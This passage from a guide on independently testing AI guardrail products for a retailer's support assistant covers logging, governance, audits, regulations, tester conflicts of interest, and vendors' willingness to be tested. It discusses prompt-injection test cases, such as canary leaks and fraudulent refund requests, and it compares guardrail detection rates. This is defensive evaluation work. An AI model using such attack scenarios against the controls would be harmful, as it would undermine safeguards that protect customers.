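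Some decisions can be traced only as far as a classifier score. If the clause blocks all text that scores above 0.5, the log can show who chose that threshold and which version of the classifier produced the score, but not why a given text scored 0.64. The retailer can still hold someone responsible for the threshold. That is harder when a vendor describes its policies as "self-learning", which NSS Labs treats as a red flag if nobody is accountable for what the policies learn.

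SecureIQLab also checks for separation of duties, meaning that different people hold different powers over the policies. The tester should therefore check whether one person can use two accounts to propose and approve the same change. The retailer may want to let a single employee tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, with the change expiring after a day. In that case, the tester checks that the employee can't loosen the rules the same way.

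Restoring an old policy may not restore the old behaviour, because the old rules will act on new scores if the vendor has since updated its cloud classifier. The log should record both the policy version and the classifier version, and the prepared messages should score well above or below the threshold so that small variations don't affect the result.

#### Alerts

At the rates calculated earlier, alerting staff to every block would produce 2,188 alerts a day, over nine in ten of them false. The retailer therefore alerts staff only to serious events, such as a canary appearing in a stranger's chat or a refund request on somebody else's order. Other blocks go into the log and a daily summary.

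Companies usually collect security events from many programs in a SIEM (security information and event management system). The tester records when the event leaves the control, when it arrives in the SIEM and when a person acknowledges the alert, so the retailer knows which step to speed up. The alert should also identify the session and the article, because staff can't do much with a message that reads only "policy violation". Even if all 20 alerts arrive in time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%, so the retailer should keep recording the times after launch.

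#### Protecting the log

The retailer can make tampering visible by storing with each entry a checksum calculated from that entry and the previous checksum. If someone edits an old entry, the later checksums no longer match. But an administrator with enough access could recalculate the whole chain or delete the most recent entries without causing a mismatch. The retailer can make both detectable by sending the latest checksum and the number of entries to a separate system every few minutes. The tester should try both kinds of tampering and see whether anyone notices.

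More complete conversation logs contain more personal data. The retailer can limit access to this data by keeping a general log with request numbers, scores and policy versions, and a restricted log with the full text. Investigators would need approval to open the restricted log.

Deletion is harder, since privacy rules may require the retailer to erase a customer's text from a log that nobody is supposed to alter. The retailer can solve most of this problem by encrypting each customer's text with a separate key and destroying the key when the text must be erased. This makes the text unreadable but leaves the log entries and their checksums in place. The tester then tries to read the text, including from backups, and repeats the checksum test.

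### What an audit can show that a test can't

Some facts about governance appear only in documents. An auditor can use them to establish that the person who approved a policy had the authority to approve it, that the legal department reviewed it beforehand, and that staff examined false alarms every month for the past year. A test covers only the days it runs. A system that refuses an unapproved change today could have accepted such a change last March while the approval step was off.

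Documents can't prove that a system behaves as they describe. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. It provides interview questions and model answers for people who assess AI systems, mainly in that government. One question is whether the logged events are sufficient for a later investigation and how they would be used to reconstruct an incident. The model answer states that they are sufficient and leaves a blank for the organisation's reasons. Someone could complete that answer convincingly without ever having tried to reconstruct an incident. The questions are meant to supplement an assessment, and a good assessor would follow this one by having an investigator try to reconstruct an incident from the logs.

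An audit's findings also depend on where the auditor starts. An auditor who picks 25 changes from the list of approvals will miss any change that was never approved. It is better to start from the current settings, work back through every change in the system's own history, and look for the matching approval. That would have revealed that the manager raised the threshold alone.

### What laws and standards require

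The best-known binding requirements are in the European Union's AI Act. As NVISO explains, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, including through adversarial inputs and poisoned data. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. A shop's support assistant would not normally be high-risk, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the retailer.

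NVISO concludes that security testing is a legal expectation for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act mainly specifies the result to be achieved, but Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics set in advance, and Article 12 requires the systems to record events automatically. The Act therefore requires testing as well as documentation, but it does not specify which attacks to use or how many misses are acceptable.

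These obligations have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.

In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. It includes security and resilience among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and covers how organisations evaluate their systems, but it doesn't set a passing threshold for controls. NIST is revising the framework, and according to a notice on the 2023 version, the White House asked it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The revision therefore won't necessarily make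 security tests stricter.

NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls (safeguards of any kind, including written procedures) to AI. An outline from NIST (2026) proposes event logging, log review, change control and penetration testing, so the finished overlays may include tests as well as records. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The volume on generative AI, which would be more relevant to the retailer, will come later, and NIST plans to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

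The work appears to be behind schedule. NIST intended to publish the first drafts by mid-2026, but the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists only the outline and a 2025 concept paper. The new title dates from October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST states that organisations will not have to use the overlays.

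*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, from the European standards organisation ETSI, became a European Standard in December 2025 and covers generative AI. An earlier version had 13 principles divided into 72 items, from secure design to the end of a system's life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI based that version on the British government's 2025 code of practice, which calls for security testing before release and for logs that support investigations. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

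ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. To certify an organisation, an auditor checks that this management system exists and that staff follow it. The certificate may be good evidence of orderly approvals, but a buyer can't learn from it how many prompt injections a control missed.

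AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, includes recurring adversarial tests, so certification depends partly on how the agent behaves. The retailer should still ask how many attacks the testers ran and how many the control missed, and check whether the tests used the same control and settings as its own assistant. The retailer can write the investigator's exercise and the other tests into the contract, whichever certificate the vendor holds.

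### Reporting governance and detection separately

One objection to governance scores is that they reward bureaucracy. NSS Labs wants security, legal and business staff to approve each policy change before it goes live. Sangfor reports that it can adapt its guardrail to a new threat within a day, but that speed helps little if three departments then take a week to approve the update. The tester can measure this delay by reporting a new attack to the retailer and recording the time until an approved rule blocks it.

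A high governance score can also hide weak detection when the two are combined into one score. Suppose one product stops 60% of attacks and scores 100 on governance, while another stops 95% and scores 60. With equal weights, the first averages 80 and the second 77.5, even though the first misses eight times as many attacks.

SecureIQLab scores security and operations separately, although its security score also gives credit for logging. Its operations score combines governance with unrelated qualities such as easy installation. To get full marks for security administration, a product needs logs that nobody can alter, but the description of the next grade, worth 75%, requires only that audit logs exist. A buyer who saw only the total score could miss that an administrator can alter the logs.

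Still, good detection may not last without governance, as the manager's change to the threshold showed in the headphone incident.

The retailer's report should give the detection and false-alarm rates separately from the governance results, and list each governance test as a pass or a failure without a total. Seven passes out of eight would look like a good score even if the one failure let any administrator switch the control off.

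## Who tests, who pays and who may publish

Every figure in the retailer's report depends on someone's choices about which attacks to send, which settings to use and which disputed results to change. If the vendor had influenced those choices, the retailer would have less reason to trust the same detection rate. A reader can't tell from the word "independent" which choices a vendor influenced, so they should ask about each one.

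| Question | In the retailer's test | What a different answer could put in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | The retailer did. | A vendor can pick a tester known for mild reports. |
| Who pays? | The retailer pays a fixed fee, whatever the result. | The tester may soften the report to keep a client. |
| Who selects the cases? | The tester does, and the vendor doesn't see them beforehand. | The cases may suit one product. |
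| Who sets the configuration? | The tester uses the vendor's defaults first. The vendor then has two days to tune the control. | A rival's product may run on poor settings. |
| Who sees the results first? | The retailer and the vendor receive them on the same day. | Whoever sees them early can press for changes. |
| Who can stop publication? | Nobody can, but the vendor may add a comment. | Readers may see only the good results. |
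| What does the tester earn afterwards? | It accepts no work from the vendor for two years. | The tester may go easy on a future customer. |

The retailer isn't neutral either. The manager who recommended the control may want it to pass, and a colleague negotiating the price may want it to fail. The tester should therefore report to someone who had no part in choosing the product, such as the head of internal audit.

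### When the audited company pays

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

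Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Of the 473 plants in their study, random assignment put 233 under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
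2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning the plant. Half of these checks took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

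Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by 80%. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. The difference remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself, which suggests that the new scheme did more than attract more honest auditors.

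The trial can't separate the effect of payment from the effects of random assignment and checking, because the researchers introduced all three together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. Without checks, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, though the rates were similar in both groups.

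Tests of AI controls also differ from pollution audits. The law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and the regulator could have their electricity cut off, whereas a vendor can usually sell its control without any test. A testing firm that publishes its reports has a reputation with buyers to protect, which may keep it more honest than an auditor whose reports the regulator barely reviewed. Because of these differences, the trial's 80% figure can't be applied to AI testing, but the trial still gives good reason to worry about testers whom vendors choose and pay.

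The retailer can still copy the unannounced checks by hiring a second tester to rerun 400 of the 2,000 attacks, chosen at random, on the same frozen version of the control. The first tester knows this will happen but not which attacks the second will use. If the first tester reported 20 misses across all 2,000, the second should find about four and would be very unlikely to find 15 by chance.

### Income after the test

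SecureIQLab funds its own test of AI controls, so no vendor can threaten to withhold a testing fee. It also chooses the test cases and keeps editorial control over the reports. But after the test, vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing.

Vendors with good results have the most reason to buy, because they can use the results in their marketing. Palo Alto Networks (2026), for instance, claimed in a headline that SecureIQLab's cloud firewall report "validates" the company's "cloud leadership".

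Suppose the rights cost $20,000 and only vendors that score above 90% want them. If nine of 12 vendors reach that score, the tester can earn $180,000. If harder attacks reduce that number to three, the tester can earn only $60,000. The tester would therefore earn more from an easier test, even if it treated every vendor alike. However, a badge that almost every vendor can display is worth less to each of them, and buyers may start to ignore it.

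The sale of marketing rights therefore gives readers more reason to doubt that the attacks were difficult than to doubt the products' ranking. A tester might also be tempted to favour a vendor that buys the rights every year. Readers could judge this better if the tester published the price of the rights and who bought them.

SecureIQLab claims on its website that paying for its own firewall test ensures "independent and unbiased results". Self-funding removes one source of bias, but the tester still has to earn the money back. In its plan for AI controls, SecureIQLab also declares no known conflicts of interest, but only in the selection of vendors.

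NSS Labs may have commercial ties to vendors too, since its website lists testing for security vendors among its services. A buyer should ask whether any vendor in a comparison was a paying client in the past two years, even though the tester may have good reasons to be fair to such a client.

### Vendors that help write the criteria

NSS Labs' paper advises buyers on what to demand from companies like the ones that employ its five outside contributors. Two work for F5, two for AWS and one for Microsoft. F5 also distributes the paper on its own website.

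The paper contains no test results that the contributors could have inflated, but they could have influenced its questions. Engineers naturally think of the problems their own product solves, and may not suggest questions that would reveal its weaknesses. The paper also concentrates on controls outside the model, which the contributors' employers sell. A paper written with SRLabs, which doubts that filters can fix prompt injection, might have given more space to redesigning the application.

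Some of this influence may carry over into the test. Six of the seven dimensions that NSS Labs (2026) first announced for its test match areas in the buyers' paper. All six are sensible to test, and engineers who know the products can keep a tester from misunderstanding them. Both buyers and vendors could comment on the draft method. If NSS Labs published those comments and the changes that followed, outsiders could see whose advice it took.

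Keysight, the lead partner, helps develop and run the test. Keysight sells testing equipment, so it benefits if companies test AI controls more often, whichever control does best. NSS Labs doesn't say in its announcement whether Keysight pays for its role.

A buyer can still use the paper's questions, as long as it adds its own. The vendors' involvement would matter more if NSS Labs used the same criteria to rank F5, AWS or Microsoft above a competitor that didn't help write them.

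### Developers who test their own product

The conflict is most direct when a developer compares its own product with its competitors'. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four products, including their company's DKnownAI Guard. Recall is the detection rate, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless inputs a product let through.

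| Product | Harmful inputs caught (of 852) | Recall | Harmless inputs allowed (of 166) | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 | 96.5% | 150 | 90.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 812 | 95.3% | 145 | 87.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 | 87.2% | 149 | 89.8% |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 | 83.9% | 142 | 85.5% |

The company's own product came first on both measures, but it beat Lakera by only ten harmful inputs and AWS by only one harmless input. Matching the results case by case, as in the retailer's comparison before and after tuning, would show whether the lead over Lakera could be luck, but Li and colleagues report only the totals.

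The labels matter even more with such small margins. Li and colleagues drew 1,018 inputs at random from eight public collections, where all were labelled malicious or harmful. They reviewed each input themselves and relabelled 166 as harmless. They rightly did this before running the products, but they don't report whether outsiders checked the labels or how often the reviewers disagreed. People who build a guardrail are likely to judge harm by the same standard they built into it. Changing ten labels could erase the lead over Lakera in recall, and changing one could erase the lead over AWS on harmless inputs.

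Li and colleagues also decided what counted as a block for each competitor: any harm score above zero for Azure, but only high-confidence detections for Lakera. A lower threshold could have let Lakera catch more attacks, though probably with more false alarms. The paper gives no version numbers, so anyone repeating the test can't be sure they have the same products.

These choices cast doubt on the ranking at the top, where the margins are tiny. The recall gap between DKnownAI Guard and Azure is more credible, because Azure missed 107 more attacks even at its most sensitive setting. Someone else would still need to confirm it, since the developers could have trained their product on the same public collections.

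The false-alarm figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, because all the harmless inputs came from collections of attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the low true negative rates to the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves". But in their conclusion they treat Azure's low rate as a sign of a deficiency common to current guardrails.

To their credit, they publish the counts and name their product in the first sentence. They could make the comparison much more convincing by giving the unlabelled inputs to outside reviewers and letting each competitor choose its own settings.

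### AMTSO's rules for testers and vendors

Antivirus companies and testing firms argued over similar problems long before AI controls existed. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out how the two sides should deal with each other. SecureIQLab designed its AI test to comply with version 1.3 of the standard, which may differ in detail from the 2019 version, 1.2.

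**Notice.** A tester must notify the vendors it may test of its plan at least five business days, and at most two months, before the test starts. AMTSO's register lists SecureIQLab's notice on 23 March and the start of the test on 4 April, while SecureIQLab's timetable lists the start as 1 April. Either start date meets the five-day minimum, even though AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days.

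**Disclosure.** The published report must disclose who funded the test, how the tester obtained the products, any serious conflicts of interest, and any other services the tester offers vendors. Participating vendors must disclose features that interfere with testing and any unusual difference between the product they submit and the one they sell. AMTSO calls a version built to do well in tests a "golden sample". The retailer's tester can check for one by buying the control through an ordinary account and comparing its decisions on a few hundred messages with those of the submitted version.

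The tester must treat all products alike, including the product of a vendor that commissioned the test. It must not show the test cases to only some vendors beforehand or let only some products update. Vendors may release ordinary updates during the test, but they must not change a product to affect the result.

**Vendor comment.** A vendor that accepts these duties becomes a participant at no extra charge. It can check how the tester configured its product and publish a comment on the results on AMTSO's website. The tester may reply once. Other vendors can comment only on why they did not become participants. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight Windows security products, two of which belong to participants. The vendors of the other six therefore have no right to comment officially on their results.

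AMTSO confirms that a test followed these rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the results are accurate. A tester could notify every vendor, disclose all its income and still use attacks that any product would stop.

Small errors can also get past this process. The signed declaration in SecureIQLab's AI plan gives the register number of the company's cloud firewall test, presumably left over from an earlier document. The mistake doesn't affect the results, but a reader who looks up the number will find the wrong test.

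#### The two-week dispute window

Testers make mistakes, and the vendor is often the first to notice. SecureIQLab gives vendors two weeks after they receive their results to dispute them with evidence. It will retest a product if the vendor proves a configuration error, and it applies any scoring change to all vendors. SecureIQLab makes the final decision and doesn't change results after publishing the final reports.

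Disputes tend to push scores upwards, because vendors have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose the retailer's tester recorded 30 misses among 600 refund attacks, but six of those misses were really blocks, and six of the recorded blocks were really misses. The true number of misses is still 30, or 5%. The vendor successfully disputes the six false misses, and nobody disputes the six false blocks. The reported figure then falls to 24 misses, or 4%, although the original 5% was correct. To reduce this bias, the tester should check a random sample of the recorded blocks as carefully as it checks the disputed misses.

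AMTSO allows testers to limit disputes to participants, or even to clients who pay for consulting, as long as the test plan discloses the policy. If some vendors used the process and others had no access to it, the report must make that clear next to the scores. A buyer should look for that note, because a product may have gained a point or two only because its maker could correct errors. SecureIQLab's plan mentions no fee for disputes.

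### Accredited laboratories and bank validators

An accreditation body can check whether a laboratory is competent to run particular tests, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff, methods, records and impartiality. Accreditation applies only to the listed methods, so being accredited to test network equipment does not show that a laboratory can test for prompt injection.

A testing company can obtain an ISO 9001 certificate for its quality management without any check of its attack methods. *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) describes AV-Comparatives as having "ISO certification". A buyer who reads this should ask which standard is meant and which of the firm's activities the certification covers.

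Accreditation will be more useful once testers agree on how to measure AI controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes that the US government's AI Action Plan directed NIST to support a new science of measurement for AI. That suggests the field still lacks methods mature enough for accreditors to use when assessing laboratories.

Banks have long used a different approach, in which the validator may work for the same company as the developer. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. The regulators generally expected a model's validators to have no role in building or using it and no stake in its approval. Validators also needed the expertise to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent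 person reviewed their work critically.

The agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new version appears to exclude generative AI, so a bank can't assume that following it is enough when validating a chatbot's control. The idea is still useful to the retailer, whose own staff could test the control if they had no part in buying it and had the power to delay its launch. An outside tester may be more independent, but its report achieves little if nobody at the retailer has to act on it.

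### Who checks the testers

The companies that testers judge helped create AMTSO. Of the 15 people in the working group on its 2019 standard, ten worked for security vendors and only two for testing laboratories. This helps explain why the standard gives vendors detailed rights to notice and comment, though it also prohibits them from manipulating tests. Companies that buy security products had no representative in the group, and they might have asked for more about the difficulty of the attacks. AMTSO (2026) announced in April that it was forming a group on AI-related issues, so buyers may have a chance to raise this.

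In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published AEF-1, a minimum standard for outside evaluators of advanced AI models. It covers their independence, their access to the systems they test, and how openly they report. In January 2026, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The retailer's test is closer to the lowest level, since it covers one version for a limited time and relies on the vendor not to change that version.

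At the state level, Illinois SB 315 deals with independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI systems. Under the original bill, certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. That could have encouraged them to seek out the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's plants could shop for an auditor. Much would therefore have depended on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

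California's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Buyers could use the register to look up complaints about a tester, but enrolment would not prove that the tester can attack a control competently.

Bills often change before they become law, so anyone relying on these should check the current text. All three measures mainly target AI developers and their auditors, so a retailer that commissions a test of a control can't count on them to keep its tester independent. The retailer should therefore put its answers to the seven questions into the contract and require the tester to declare any payment from the vendor, including payments made after the report comes out.

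## What a vendor's willingness to be tested shows

The retailer can put these terms into a contract only if the vendor accepts a test. If a second vendor offers a cheaper control but declines to have it tested, NSS Labs would take this unwillingness to take part in "meaningful validation" as a sign of immaturity. It says the same of vendors that restrict their customers' own testing or withhold detailed records of what the control did.

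NSS Labs tests these products itself, so it benefits if buyers distrust vendors that don't take part. Because the claim includes the word "meaningful", a vendor could agree with it and still turn down a test it considers badly designed.

### Why silence can reveal low quality

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more precise version of the argument in 1981. Suppose ten vendors each sell one control, and the controls stop 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of attacks. Each vendor knows its own figure, a free test would prove it, and buyers pay more for a control they expect to stop more attacks.

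1. If no vendor publishes a result, buyers can expect only the average, 55%.
2. The vendor of the 100% control gains by publishing. The other nine now average 50%.
3. The vendor of the 90% control then gains by publishing too, which lowers the average of the rest to 45%.
4. This continues until only the worst vendor is silent, and buyers correctly assume the worst about it.

The cost of testing stops the process early. Suppose a test costs each vendor as much as 18 extra points would earn it. The vendor of the 50% control still publishes, because it is left with the equivalent of 32 points, and buyers would expect 30% if it stayed silent. The vendor of the 40% control stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 22 points instead of 25. Four vendors are now silent, so buyers can't tell the 40% control from the 10% one.

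The argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products, that buyers believe the results and notice when one is missing, and that everyone agrees on what counts as better. These assumptions, which Dranove and Jin (2010) review in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, are all doubtful for AI controls. A vendor that has tested its product only on public attack collections may honestly overestimate it. Buyers seldom know which vendors a tester approached. And a control that checks tool calls very well may do badly in a test of mostly chat messages.

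Evidence from other markets is mixed. Until 1994, American makers of salad dressing could choose whether to print the fat content on the label. Alan Mathios found that the low-fat dressings all carried it, as the theory predicts. But when labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Ginger Jin found that American health insurers used voluntary quality reports to stand out from their rivals, and that they had less reason to disclose in the most competitive markets. A good insurer might therefore stay silent because a report would not set it apart.

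### How much a refusal should change the retailer's mind

Suppose half of the controls on the market would pass the retailer's test. If 80% of the vendors with good products accept the test and 30% of those with bad products do, then out of 100 vendors of each kind, 20 good and 70 bad ones refuse. A vendor that refuses has a 22% chance of being good (20 of 90). In general, if *g* is the share of good products, *a* the share of good vendors that accept and *b* the share of bad vendors that accept:

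chance that a refuser is good = *g*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to three kinds of test. All the acceptance rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured real ones.

| Kind of test | Good vendors that accept | Bad vendors that accept | Chance that a refuser is good | Chance that an accepter is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fair and relevant | 80% | 30% | 22% | 73% |
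| Costly or distrusted | 40% | 30% | 46% | 57% |
| Cheap, but failures stay private | 80% | 70% | 40% | 53% |

When a test is costly or distrusted, a refusal lowers the retailer's estimate only from 50% to 46%. A refusal is strong evidence only when a vendor with a good product would have little reason to refuse.

The result also depends on what share of the controls on the market would pass. If only one in five would, a vendor's control has a 7% chance of passing if the vendor refuses the cheap and fair test and a 40% chance if it accepts, so most vendors that accept would fail.

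Even a vendor's refusal to take a fair test is weak evidence compared with a small measurement. In a set of 200 attacks, a control that stops 99% would miss about two, and one that stops 90% would miss about 20. If the retailer can obtain the cheaper control and run 200 attacks against it, the vendor's reason for declining hardly matters.

### The vendors that left MITRE's evaluation

The best-documented refusals involve a different kind of product, endpoint detection and response software, which watches a company's computers for signs of an intruder. MITRE, the nonprofit behind *SAFE-AI*, evaluates this software every year by imitating real attackers step by step and recording which steps each product detects. Vendors take part voluntarily. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew that September.

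All three gave much the same reason, that they wanted to focus on other work. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the decision let Microsoft concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers. Palo Alto Networks also wanted to redirect its engineers, and added that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds and still took part in many other outside tests.

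If that record is accurate, fear of a bad result is an unlikely motive. It is still possible, because a company with two perfect results gains little from a third and could damage its reputation with a worse one. The company's statement doesn't explain why the evaluation had been worth the engineers' time for the previous six years.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave a fuller account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He agreed that the evaluation takes a lot of vendors' time and conceded that MITRE, which tries to make each round harder, may have gone too far. He also acknowledged that MITRE had stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's aims. Clancy's account is more credible because it includes faults of his own organisation. But a harder test could deter a vendor either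 because the vendor thinks it is unfair or because it expects to do badly. For example, the 2025 round was the first to imitate attacks on cloud systems, according to MITRE (2025), and a vendor might have stayed away for either reason.

#### What taking part proved

The vendors that stayed did not necessarily respect the test more than those that left. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity. CrowdStrike still took part that year and reported that it had detected everything.

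MITRE's format makes such results easier to get. According to IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, MITRE names the attackers months in advance, and vendors configure their products for those attackers and may change settings during the run as long as MITRE marks the change. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) describes how some vendors in the 2024 round configured their products to turn all kinds of background noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only some of its results, used unrealistic settings or treated the evaluation as a competition.

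The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Techzine reports that about two thirds of the products in 2024 detected less than half of what they should have, while the average in 2025 was close to 100%. It notes that the weaker participants had left, but departures can't explain the whole change. Comparing Techzine's list for 2025 with MITRE's for 2024 shows that 11 of the 19 vendors left, eight returned and three others joined. About 13 of the 19 had done badly in 2024. Palo Alto Networks, one of the 11 that left, claimed a perfect result that year, so at most ten of those 11 were among the 13. At least three weak performers must therefore have returned, and their improvement must be due to better products, better preparation or an easier measure.

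Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* interprets the absences as a sign that some vendors put their own product work first, probably because of changes in their investments and in the market. Later events support that interpretation for Palo Alto Networks. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the company has joined a new programme from the British tester SE Labs, along with CrowdStrike and Sophos. A buyer who took its withdrawal as a refusal of all outside testing would have been wrong, although the company got to choose the replacement.

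A test that relies on volunteers also gives vendors some power over its design. MITRE (2025) promised more dialogue with vendors for the 2026 round. The vendors' advice could make the test more realistic, but MITRE has lost almost two thirds of its participants in three years, which gives it a reason to make the next round easier.

### Contracts and lawsuits that keep testers out

Some vendors also restrict tests through their licences, by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose team compared several databases in 1983. Oracle's product did badly, and Oracle then added such a clause to its licence. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, from using a similar clause, partly because its wording could mislead customers. The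 ruling did not make all such clauses invalid.

Some restrictions on publishing test results aren't meant to hide them. The AWS service terms, for example, have let customers publish benchmarks if they accept that AWS may test their products in return and include enough detail for others to repeat the tests, which a good tester would do anyway. A complete ban is worse for buyers because it also blocks favourable results, so they can't learn anything from the absence of bad ones. But many companies copy their licence terms from older contracts, so a vendor's refusal to waive the ban is stronger evidence than the ban itself. The retailer should therefore ask for a written waiver before it draws any conclusions.

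In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in Delaware to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon software. CrowdStrike claimed that NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly and broken licence terms, and that the test was incomplete. The court declined to block publication, and NSS Labs published a poor rating for Falcon.

The following year NSS Labs brought an antitrust case in California against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. It alleged that vendors had agreed to avoid testers that did not follow AMTSO's standard and had used licence terms to block other testers. The defendants disputed this, and the case ended without a trial.

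In May 2019 NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled. NSS Labs acknowledged that it had tested Falcon without properly switching on the features that block attacks, and that the results were inaccurate. CrowdStrike had therefore been right to object, at least on this point. A buyer in 2017 who followed the rule about unwilling vendors would have counted the lawsuit against CrowdStrike, even though the test was partly at fault. Still, suing to stop publication is a drastic response to a configuration error. A vendor has much less reason to sue if the tester accepts evidence of mistakes and retests, as SecureIQLab's dispute process allows.

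### Opt-out rules and missing names

SecureIQLab's plan for AI controls lets it buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer, so a vendor can't avoid the test just by declining an invitation. It has to ask to opt out. SecureIQLab considers only three grounds:

- the product is outside the scope of the test
- the product is not generally available, for example because it is still in beta
- SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results would not serve the public interest

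The report lists a vendor as "Participant, not tested" if it opts out before SecureIQLab finishes configuring the products, and as "Tested, not published" if it opts out after testing. The plan doesn't give a label for a vendor that leaves between those stages, which were more than two weeks apart in the original timetable.

These rules restrict the reasons for opting out, but the opt-out period runs until the end of the dispute phase, when vendors have already received their results. A vendor with a bad score could therefore ask SecureIQLab to withhold it on public-interest grounds. SecureIQLab has to agree, and a serious flaw that the vendor can't fix quickly might be a good reason to wait. But the plan already lets vendors repair newly discovered vulnerabilities before SecureIQLab discloses them, so SecureIQLab rarely needs to withhold a score to give them time.

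Neither label includes the reason. "Tested, not published" could describe a product that SecureIQLab found to be out of scope or one that failed most of the test, and buyers will probably suspect the second. Printing the accepted reason and the date of the request beside the label would be fairer to vendors with sound reasons and more useful to buyers. "Participant, not tested" is also misleading, because a vendor could advertise itself as a participant even though no attack ever reached its product.

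A reader should also compare the products in the final report with the 18 that SecureIQLab originally considered. If results appear for 12, the other six may have opted out, been unavailable or never been invited.

Other testers name only the products that pass. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 business security products earned certification but doesn't name the other three. In another test, AV-Comparatives (2026) also leaves out the names of vendors that miss certification and gives them private feedback. This probably attracts vendors that would otherwise be afraid to enter, and the feedback may improve their products. But a buyer who can't find a vendor on the list doesn't know whether it failed or never took part. A bad vendor risks little by entering, so a vendor's acceptance of such a test is about as informative as acceptance in the last row of the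 earlier table. SecureIQLab's test of web protection products is more informative because SecureIQLab named all 12 vendors and published their full results.

### A scoring sheet for willingness

Most vendors will agree to some kind of test, so the retailer learns more by asking how much each will accept. The sheet lists seven requests, ordered roughly by how much a vendor with a weak product would fear them. A vendor gets no points for a request it refuses without offering an alternative.

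| Request | Two points | One point |
|---|---|---|
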